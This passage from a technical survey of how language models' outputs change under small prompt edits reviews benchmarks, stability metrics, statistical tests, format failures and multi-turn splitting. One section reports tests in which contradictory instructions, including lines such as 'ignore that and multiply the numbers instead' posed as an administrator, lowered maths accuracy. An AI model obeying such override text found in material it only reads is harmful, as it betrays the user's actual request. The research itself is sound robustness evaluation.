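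A language model that writes test prompts can write bad ones, so a second model, GPT-5-mini, checked every new version. Its instructions included the scoring program's code, which let it compare each prompt's requirements with what the program would accept. Dong and colleagues tested this checker by putting errors into 3,000 prompts, and it flagged 2,997. Deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so the checker could miss more in practice.

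Some of the original IFEval prompts were also faulty. One required the letter "o" at least six times, but the program accepted only answers with fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using commas. No model can reliably pass such a test under any wording, so Dong and colleagues corrected the faulty prompts before measuring anything.

A different approach is to damage or decorate questions from existing benchmarks. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use four groups of changes:

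- **Word-level changes**: typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding**: quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at the start and end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation**: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase alongside the question.
- **Paraphrasing**: the same question with different words or sentence structure.

The study counts a change as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 applied this test to 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes and found only five violations. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94 per cent of cases. The violations involved words that express the logic of a question, such as "greater than".

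A stricter test of meaning gives a lower figure. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a software library of 68 changes and uses a judge model to check whether the original and changed texts mean the same. Layout changes and padding passed every time, but word-level changes passed 74 per cent of the time. Deliberate changes to the content passed 15 per cent of the time, so the judge did not approve everything. The paper also records the edit distance between the two texts, because a pass on two nearly identical texts is weak evidence that a change preserves meaning.

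The two studies used different judges and texts, and they also asked different questions. A typo may make a sentence in a support ticket less clear and still leave the right urgency label obvious. Romanou and colleagues' test is therefore closer to what type preservation requires, although a new specification may need a new check, as their results on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks, illustrate. When they split words in the prompt, models copied the broken words into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. Word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37 per cent to under 1 per cent. A model that copies a name exactly as the prompt spells it has arguably followed instructions, so it is unclear whether these changes left the specification unchanged.

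The changes are not always small either. By default, each word has a 50 per cent chance of getting a typo, a far higher rate than most people's.

### Requiring every version to pass

Dong and colleagues score each group of k versions with a measure called reliable@k:

reliable@k = 1 if the output meets its specification under all k versions, and 0 otherwise

A model's result is the average over the 541 groups. Decoding is greedy, so each version gets one output, which either passes or fails. If p(c) is 0 or 1 for every context, reliable@k is the worst-case robustness of the group, with the k versions as the neighbourhood. When k is 1, reliable@k is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

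They tested 46 models, 20 of them proprietary and 26 open. Here are the results for four of them:

| Model | Original prompt passes | All ten versions pass | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. Accuracy on the original prompts did not determine the order. Among the open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th when all ten versions had to pass.

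A fall of this kind is expected from any imperfect model, because ten tests give it more chances to fail than one. If GPT-5 passed each version with probability 0.959, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent of groups. It actually passed all ten in 78 per cent, which suggests that its failures cluster. It may fail several versions of one request and none of another. If Qwen3-0.6B's failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.4 per cent of groups, compared with the measured 22 per cent.

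The same numbers could arise without clustering if the new versions were easier than the originals and GPT-5 passed about 97.8 per cent of them. But Dong and colleagues think that distractors and reconfigured tasks are, if anything, harder, because they require more planning. If so, with independent failures GPT-5 would pass every version in fewer than 66 per cent of groups, and the evidence for clustering would be stronger.

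Differences in difficulty are a more serious problem for reliable@10 as a measure of stability. A model may fail a reconfigured prompt because the new task is harder, which has little to do with sensitivity to wording. Using only the original prompts and their rephrasings gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 passed all four of these versions in 90.4 per cent of groups, so rephrasing lowered its score by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for the full set of ten. Part of the difference between these two drops arises because ten versions are harder to pass than four.

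Difficulty does not explain every failure. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 10,944 variations of 48 prompts with a length requirement. They varied the number of words from 50 to 800 in steps of ten and used "at least", "at most" and "around" with each number. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could cause many prompts to fail, even though the new task is no harder, since any text within 600 words is also within 610.

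The requirement itself makes a large difference. For six strong models, Dong and colleagues compare accuracy with reliable@10 for each kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Mean accuracy | Mean reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Include a title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Answer in JSON | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| Use only capital letters | 79.7% | 38.7% |

The JSON figures would worry the company with the support tickets, since a model can produce valid JSON most of the time and still fail under at least one of ten prompts in almost half of the groups. But the sample is small. Each model's percentage is a multiple of 1/17, which suggests that only 17 prompts require JSON.

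IFEval++ also does not check the content of the answers. A 400-word post about gardening would pass the length test on the sleep prompt. For the support tickets, this is like testing whether the output has an allowed label (T2) but not whether the label is correct (T3).

### Losses, variance and rankings

Older studies of prompt sensitivity often summarize a set of accuracies with one of two numbers. Sclar and colleagues (2023), who studied prompt formatting, used performance spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark of deliberately altered prompts, uses the performance drop rate, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the original accuracy. The four ticket prompts from earlier, with success rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.40, have a spread of 0.55. Changing from the original prompt to the worst one gives a drop rate of 0.55 / 0.95 ≈ 58 per cent.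 The same loss of accuracy gives a weaker model a higher drop rate, because its original accuracy is lower.

Romanou and colleagues report the loss in percentage points under the most damaging change in each group. Averaged over the four groups and six multiple-choice benchmarks, the loss was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest average degradation they report is about 21 per cent, though Tran quotes 12 per cent for the same benchmark, apparently from another version of the paper. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the newest commercial models measured, but both companies have since released stronger models, to which these numbers may not apply.

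The net change in accuracy can hide much of a model's instability, because changing a prompt may correct some answers while making others wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a rewording makes five of those answers wrong but corrects five others. Accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the model answers only 85 questions correctly under both wordings. Tran found this pattern after replacing words with others that people often confuse. The net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model, but about fifty of each model's answers changed.

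To capture such changes, Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in correctness into two parts. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The term Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. The term E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. If the model answers a question correctly under a fraction q of the versions, that question contributes q(1 − q) to this average. For example, take a model that is always right on two questions, right half the time on a third and always wrong on a fourth:

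- The model is right 62.5 per cent of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234.
- The average variance within a question is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.063.
- The prompt's share of the variance is therefore 0.063 / 0.234 ≈ 27 per cent.

Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

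The score is easy to misread because it is a share of the variation, not a rate of failure. A model that answers each question correctly under 98 per cent of the versions scores 100 per cent, because no question is harder for it than another. A model that is always right on half of the questions, and right under half of the versions on the rest, scores only 67 per cent, although its answers change far more often. Reports of the score therefore need to include the total variance or the number of answers that change.

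Prompt changes can also alter which model looks best. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models before and after each change, and the order differed in 63 per cent of cases. Some of these differences may be minor. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers it only to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, not much lower than after one swap, but 0.63 with blank lines around the prompt, which is a considerable change in order.

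### Separating the wording from chance

Suppose the ticket model meets its specification with probability 0.9 under each of two wordings. If the company samples one reply from each, the chance that one passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. If the second wording instead lowers the probability of passing to 0.8, the chance that they disagree is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 per cent. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of whether the second wording made the model less reliable.

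Looking for the worst wording makes the problem larger. Suppose the company tries ten wordings, each with a true success rate of 90 per cent, and samples 20 replies from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 79 per cent by chance. To avoid this bias, the company can pick the worst wording from one set of replies and estimate its success rate from a fresh set.

Dong and colleagues compared the effect of new versions with the effect of repetition. They sampled ten answers to each original prompt and counted how often all ten passed, a measure called pass^10:

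| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, ten times | Ten versions, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repetition alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 20 points, but the ten versions lowered every model's score more than repetition did. The difference between the last two columns doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the repeated answers came from random sampling and the answers to the ten versions came from greedy decoding. If the answers to the ten versions had also come from random sampling, both the sampling and the changes to the prompt would have affected the last column.

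The brittleness score has a similar limitation. The full decomposition by Romanou and colleagues has a third term for variation between runs of the same prompt, but they ran each version only once and could not estimate this term. Any such variation counts towards the prompt's share, so they describe that share as an upper bound.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a way to test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Their null hypothesis is that the original and changed prompts give the same distribution of outputs. The test works as follows:

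1. Sample k outputs from each prompt.
2. Turn every output into an embedding and compute the cosine similarity of pairs, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original outputs. Separately, collect the similarities between each original output and each output from the changed prompt.
4. Measure how much the two collections differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
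5. Pool all 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and compute the divergence again. Repeat this B times.

If the prompts give the same distribution, the real split is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is (1 + m) / (1 + B), where m of the B random splits have a divergence at least as large as that of the real split. For example, if 9 of 999 random splits reach the real value, p is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. The test shuffles outputs rather than similarities because two similarities that involve the same output are not independent. Shuffling requires no further model runs, so the test needs only 2k outputs however large B is.

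A small p-value is evidence that the outputs have changed, but not that they have become worse, because the test measures output invariance rather than type preservation. The test can also miss a change that matters. The replies `{"urgency": "high"}` and `{"urgency": "low"}` differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close. Rauba and colleagues note that a large p-value means only that their similarity measure detected no shift.

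The same shuffling works for type preservation if the company replaces the similarities with passes and failures. Suppose 9 of 10 replies pass under the original wording and 4 of 10 under the new one. About 6 per cent of the ways to divide these 20 replies into two groups of ten give a gap of at least five passes in either direction. With so few replies, even a drop from 90 to 40 per cent is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

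With thousands of replies, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant, so a report should also give the size of the change. Rauba and colleagues use the divergence itself to measure it. Testing many wordings also requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because if the company tests 20 harmless changes independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

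### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

A model may also seem unstable because the scoring method treats equivalent answers differently. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each, and compared common scoring rules with a judge model that checked each reply against the correct answer.

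For multiple-choice questions, the common rule was to take the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, without looking at a written reply. These probabilities could be a poor guide to the model's final answer if it would have written a sentence before naming its choice.

Accuracy varied much less across versions when a judge replaced the rule. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rule ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across versions, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge model gave similar results.

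Like a judge, a careful scoring rule can work well. Hua and colleagues scored MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, with a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable as the judge's. Their evidence against scoring by rule therefore applies only to crude rules.

Their own data also show that part of the sensitivity is real. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 versions. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73 per cent of the questions, while correctness depended on the version for the other 27 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it depended on the version for 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues consider 73 per cent high and take it as support for their conclusion, but a company that has to choose one wording may well be concerned that it determines whether the answer is correct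 for more than a quarter of the questions.

Average accuracy over many questions can stay almost constant even when individual answers change. In the annotated sample from ARC-Challenge, correctness changed for 14 per cent of Gemma-2's answers, which would be 140 questions in a test of 1,000. If the versions affect these questions independently, the standard deviation of overall accuracy is at most √(140 × 0.25) ≈ 6 questions, or 0.6 percentage points. This is close to the 0.5 points that the judge found. A small standard deviation therefore does not show that a model preserves the type of each answer.

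Later results from Romanou and colleagues bear on the dispute, although they did not set out to settle it. The models they tested could write freely before giving an option in a fixed answer tag, so the scoring did not depend on the probabilities of the options. A program still had to find the tag, and a correct answer outside it would not count. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, they left out every question where the program failed to extract an answer. When the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its accuracy from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent. Failed extraction cannot account for this modest loss.

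Whether a strict rule is too crude also depends on how the output is used. A judge model would probably accept `Sure! {"urgency": "high"}` as a correct answer to the payroll ticket, but the company's queueing program would not, so the change of format is a real failure for the company. The same is true of many requirements in IFEval++, where the user asked for a specific format. Even there, a scoring program can implement its specification incorrectly. One of the original IFEval programs was supposed to count occurrences of the symbol "#", but it could count only the letters from a to z.

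## Which changes to a context break the output

A stability score averaged over many kinds of change does not show which changes caused failures or which requirements the output missed. A model's reply to a support ticket may be invalid JSON (a format failure), lack an allowed label (a constraint failure) or have the wrong label (a correctness failure). Most studies score only one or two of these failure types, so the evidence on each kind of change is uneven.

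### Rewording the request

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, tested eight open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models had to assign 4,000 news articles to four categories and reply with only a JSON object. The object had three fields: the label, a supporting passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the article, and a list of three short phrases, also copied. Each model answered a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, three times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

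A program searched each reply for a JSON object, ignoring any text around it, and then checked the constraints on the three fields. To compare labels between prompts, it also accepted a clearly stated category in malformed JSON. The table gives the results for five of the models, using the lowest-scoring of the three paraphrases in each case.

| Model | JSON found: base prompt | JSON found: lowest paraphrase | Constraints met: base prompt | Constraints met: lowest paraphrase | Same label as base prompt: lowest paraphrase |
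|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 51.0% | 8.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 30.9% | 50.3% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 97.4% | 96.1% | 26.0% | 9.0% | 92.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 43.2% | 40.8% | 90.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 20.4% |

Mistral-7B was stable in its labels, its format and its adherence to the constraints. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B usually chose the same label under every wording but often lost the format. LFM2-8B-A1B kept the format but broke the constraints more often. Only Olmo-3-7B changed most of its labels. Agreement between labels measures whether a model gives the same answer under different wordings, not whether that answer is correct.

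Sampling noise cannot explain the largest drops. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the base prompt three times for each article, all three replies contained JSON for 98.4 per cent of the articles. With two of the paraphrases, only about 31 per cent of its replies contained JSON.

The wording of the paraphrases may explain part of the effect, because two of them omit the word "list". The base prompt and the second paraphrase state that the three phrases must form a list, while the first and third paraphrases require only that the field contain three distinct phrases. Qwen2.5-7B produced JSON about 98 per cent of the time with the word and 31 per cent without it. In an example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model wrote the three phrases one after another without the square brackets that mark a list in JSON. That reply is invalid under either wording, so the format failure is real, but the prompt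 had also become less explicit. The missing word does not explain the results for Llama-3-8B, which produced JSON in 96 per cent of replies to the third paraphrase and did badly under the second, which includes the word.

Replies were also limited to 150 tokens. If a prompt's wording led a model to begin with a long preface, the reply could have ended before the JSON object was complete, and the program would have counted that as a format failure.

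All four prompts forbade text outside the JSON object, but the models almost always added some. No model returned JSON alone in more than 15.4 per cent of its replies under any wording, and Falcon3-7B practically never did. The company's queueing program rejects any extra text, so for the company these models would be stable mainly in that they failed under every prompt. The constraints were also difficult, and the best combination of model and prompt met them 58 per cent of the time. Even the reply that Maiti and Chowdhury print as an example of well-formed output quotes only four words, when the minimum was five.

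Greedy decoding does not prevent format failures of this kind. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models from 2025 at temperature 0 on 150 requests, with five variants of each. When a request called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered its variants in conversational prose. About 22 per cent of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78 per cent contained no allowed answer. Task type predicted this failure better than model choice did.

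The right label was missing from these replies, since the search would have found it even among extra words. The labels in the news task were much more stable, perhaps because those paraphrases left the article unchanged and set out the required fields in detail. Liu and Meng rewrote the content of the request, and some of their variants expanded it. A prose reply violates type preservation only if the variant still contains the request for a bare label.

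Paraphrases written by a language model need checking for the same reason. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted between 33 and 92 per cent of paraphrases as valid, depending on the kind of paraphrase and the model that wrote it. However, some rejected paraphrases had kept the original meaning. For example, one annotator called a sentence with "lingered" in place of "stayed" unrealistic, but another accepted it.

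Rewording seems to affect correctness less than format, at least in arithmetic. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school maths problems and tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, a small open model. Six families of changes kept the numbers and the original answer: paraphrases, typos, changes of layout, irrelevant sentences, padding and contradictory instructions. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of all the candidate problems. The score for each family gives more weight to larger changes:

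stability = Σ sᵢ × mᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the fraction of the text that changed. A model that answers correctly after a light edit (m = 0.1) and incorrectly after a heavy one (m = 0.4) has an accuracy of 50 per cent but a stability of 0.1 / 0.5 = 20 per cent.

When the problems were paraphrased, stability was 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points below the model's accuracy on the original problems. For example, o4-mini's stability was 96.5 per cent and its original accuracy was 98.0 per cent. The scoring program accepted answers in several formats and otherwise took the last number in the reply, so format failures had little effect on the scores. The problems also come from a public benchmark, so a model that saw them in training might recognize a paraphrase.

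Some requests are also more sensitive to their wording than others. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, made ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and had one model, Qwen-plus, answer them all. A second model rated the answers' quality from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average ratings had less variation between variants, and a linear fit between the two accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in average ratings.

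Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law, but the limits of the rating scale would produce part of it anyway. If ratings run from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can be at most about 22 when the average is 95, but up to about 49 when the average is 60. The ratings also measure general quality, so a low rating does not show whether the answer broke a format, a constraint or neither.

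### Format failures under a fixed prompt

Newer commercial models also break formats, even when the wording of the instructions stays the same. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. The models answered questions in three steps. They identified the people, places or organizations involved, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each step had a schema, a formal description of the fields a JSON object must have and the values they may take. The prompt included the schema and asked for JSON alone. A program checked every reply with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. If a reply failed, the program sent the error message back to the model, which had up to three more attempts.

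| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Markdown fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Markdown fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | The schema itself instead of an answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form |
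| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form |

A Markdown fence is a line of three backticks before and after code, which chat programs use to display the code in a box. The prompt explicitly forbade fences, but Claude Haiku 4.5 put them around all 475 of its first attempts. These figures show that the success rate p(c) can be well below 1 for a single prompt, but they don't measure how much rewording the prompt would change that rate.

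When the questions changed but the instructions stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 failed about equally often but often broke a different part of the specification. Under the structural rules, this change is a substitution, because new material fills a slot in the same schema. The model failed on 21.6 per cent of attempts at general-knowledge questions and 21.1 per cent of attempts at financial ones. Fences accounted for 81 per cent of its 43 failures on the general questions but only 25 per cent of its 24 failures on the financial ones, where overlong text was more common. With so few failures, the exact shares are uncertain.

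A format failure can also hide a constraint failure. When Verma removed the fences from 681 failed replies, only 48 per cent passed. Nearly all the others had text that was too long. The JSON parser had stopped at the first backtick, so its error message didn't include the length problem.

Fences can hide length violations, which can mislead someone comparing prompts. In a small side experiment, Verma added an example of a correct reply and an incorrect, fenced one to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt. Fences appeared in 25 per cent of attempts, compared with 49 per cent under the usual prompt, and visible length failures appeared in 23 per cent, compared with 14. Including the violations hidden inside fences, the length failure rates were almost equal, at 37 and 38 per cent, so the rise in visible failures is not evidence that the new prompt made the model write longer text. The two groups of questions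 were not matched, and Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt works better.

### Irrelevant text and longer prompts

Adding material that has no bearing on the answer corresponds to weakening, the rule that an unused assumption should not affect an expression's type. Golsefid tested this in two ways, by inserting irrelevant but plausible sentences into the maths problems and by padding them with inessential details. The scores again measure correctness only:

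| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

Only GPT-4o-mini did clearly worse, falling below 80 per cent of its original accuracy even at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. Phi-4-mini was less accurate on the original problems but lost no accuracy from either change. A model's general ability therefore does not reliably predict whether extra text will lower its accuracy.

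Earlier models were sometimes much more sensitive. Golsefid cites Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), who built new versions of the same 100 problems and found that adding one seemingly relevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because both the models and the additions differed. A clause that seems relevant is harder to dismiss than a stray fact, and a careful person might also hesitate over it.

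Padding a short maths problem is also a weak test of how length affects the output. The original problems are only a few sentences long, so the padded versions are probably much shorter than a prompt containing many documents. Golsefid cites earlier work by Levy and colleagues (2024) in which reasoning got worse as the input grew, even within the model's input limit. The maths results do not rule out a similar effect with long documents.

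Typos and other noise lowered Phi-4-mini's score from 72.3 to 47.2 per cent, but the other three models' scores fell by at most 4 percentage points. Contradictory instructions lowered all four models' scores. These instructions ranged from mild suggestions of another operation to commands written as if from an administrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 94.3 to 74.0 per cent and o4-mini's from 98.0 to 87.1.

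Golsefid counts contradictory instructions as harmless changes because the maths problem and its answer stay the same. But if the person who set the problem adds "ignore that and multiply the numbers instead", they may no longer want the original answer, whereas that answer still stands if the line comes from a document the model was only supposed to read. These losses therefore count as failures of type preservation only under a rule about which instructions take priority.

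### Changing the order

The evidence on order comes mainly from older models and concerns correctness rather than format. It covers three kinds of reordering:

- **Premises.** According to Golsefid, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling premises could lower accuracy on deductive reasoning by more than 30 per cent.
- **Worked examples.** Xie and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues (2022) that the order of the examples in a prompt often matters more than their number.
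- **Answer options.** They also cite Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), who found that the order of the options in multiple-choice questions biased the models' choices.

Shuffling premises is the closest match to the exchange rule. If no premise refers to another, every order supports the same conclusions, so a model that changes its conclusion when the premises are reordered has made an error.

When the answer options are reordered, a fair test checks whether the model still picks the same option, even though its letter may have changed. If the correct option moves from A to C, a model that answered "A" before should now answer "C". The rule "give the letter of the correct option" is unchanged, but the reply that satisfies it is different.

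### Splitting a request over several turns

People often begin a conversation with a vague request and add the details later. To test the effect of this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One instruction is a maths problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs, given his speed and the melting rate. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, the target and the melting rate, one at a time. Another language model acted as the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

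They compared three versions of every instruction: the original, all the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces spread over several turns. The list uses the same rewritten pieces as the conversation, so it separates the effect of rewording from the effect of splitting. Fifteen models attempted each version ten times. The tasks were writing code, database queries and calls to other programs, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. The table gives some models' average scores as a percentage of their scores on the original instructions:

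| Model | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| o3 | 98.1% | 64.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.1% | 64.5% |

Presenting the instructions as a list had little effect on the stronger models' scores, but giving them in pieces, one at a time, lowered every model's average score by at least a third. On calls to other programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 per cent with the original instructions, 98.1 per cent with the list and 36.3 per cent with the separate pieces.

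The split prompt matches the original specification only once the user has revealed every piece. The first message alone doesn't contain enough information to work out how long Jay needs. To allow for this, the scoring ended a conversation as soon as the model answered correctly, and otherwise let it continue until the user had no more pieces to reveal. The model could therefore try several times, which should have made the split version easier.

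Much of the loss came from greater variation between runs. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. In split conversations, the 90th percentile was on average 16 per cent lower than with the original instruction, but the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model could succeed in one conversation and fail in another that contained the same facts.

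A conversation can amplify small differences because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. If the model guesses the wrong speed in its first reply, that guess remains in the context after the user supplies the right one. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 on the original instructions. In split conversations, a gap of around 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0. Runs at temperature 0 can still differ by a word early on, which can change the rest of the conversation.

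In a further experiment on four of the tasks, the user ended the conversation with a message that restated every piece. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, but the model scored 90.9 per cent when it received the same pieces in a single list with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier turns, including the model's own attempts, apparently caused the remaining gap. This is a failure of weakening in which the distracting text comes partly from the model. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose complete answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those answers when the real details arrived. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so the position of a detail mattered.

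Even a short conversation can cause the problem. When the same researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two pieces.

The conversations were artificial, with a simulated user who revealed at most one piece of information per turn. Many real users give more information at once, but they may also change their minds or leave out a detail, which this user never did. Laban and Hayashi therefore think their results probably understate the problem. Judging by its title, a later paper, *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), found a similar problem. It places tasks inside ready-made conversations and uses ten paraphrases of each conversation template, which people checked for meaning, so the result is less likely to depend on one script.

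### Comparing the changes

Changes can be ranked only if they were tested on the same tasks and models, with the same scoring. Two of the studies allow such a ranking, and both mainly measure correctness. In the table, a negative loss is a gain.

| Study | Change | Average loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golsefid: percentage points, four models | Contradictory instructions | 16.9 | 10.9 to 20.3 |
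| | Typos and other noise | 7.3 | −0.9 to 25.1 |
| | Irrelevant sentences | 5.4 | −0.6 to 21.0 |
| | Padding | 4.8 | −5.3 to 24.5 |
| | Paraphrase | 2.6 | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| | Layout | 1.6 | −0.9 to 8.1 |
| Laban and Hayashi: per cent of the original score, 15 models | Request split over several turns | 39 | 33.9 to 49.5 |
| | Same pieces in one list | 5 | −3.6 to 13.5 |

The order in the middle of the first group is fragile. Typos rank second only because of Phi-4-mini, and irrelevant sentences and padding rank above paraphrases only because of GPT-4o-mini. The ranking also depends on how strong each change was, and there is no natural way to decide how many typos equal one irrelevant sentence. No comparable ranking exists for format, because the studies of format either changed only the wording or kept it fixed.

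The results from small open models apply only partly to frontier models, because stronger models generally lose less from rewording. In the study of split requests, the three weakest models lost between 8 and 14 per cent when the pieces came as a list, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. A frontier model's format compliance is therefore unlikely to fall from 98 to 31 per cent after a paraphrase, as Qwen2.5-7B's did. Smaller losses remain likely, since rephrasing also lowered GPT-5's score on IFEval++. Verma found that models from 2026 still miss formats and constraints under a fixed prompt, but those results don't show how much a new wording would change the failure rates.

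Splitting a request, by contrast, reduced scores by a similar proportion whether a model was strong or weak on complete instructions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may lose less.

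## Changes that should change the output

The edits so far were meant to keep the set of acceptable outputs the same. Other edits are just as small but change what the prompt requires. If "at least 400 words" becomes "at most 400 words", a 700-word post no longer meets the requirement. A model that gives its old answer after such an edit is wrong, even if its output is stable.

### A type that depends on the context

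Write T(c) for the set of acceptable outputs under context c. The requirement is now that the output on c′ lies in T(c′), for every c′ in the neighbourhood B. Worst-case robustness becomes:

worst case = min p(T(c′) | c′), over all c′ in B

If T(c′) is the same for every c′, this is the earlier definition. Here are three edits to the ticket prompt, with the replies of two imaginary models:

| Edit | Correct label | Model A | Model B |
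|---|---|---|---|
| None | high | high | high |
| A greeting at the start | high | high | high |
| "nobody in our office can log in" becomes "everybody in our office can log in" | low | high | low |
| The allowed labels become low, medium and urgent | urgent | high | urgent |

A test that rewards unchanged replies gives Model A three points out of three and Model B one. If the test checks each reply against T(c′), Model A gets one point and Model B gets three. The last edit also changes T2, the type of replies with an allowed label, so Model A's reply would fail even a simple format check.

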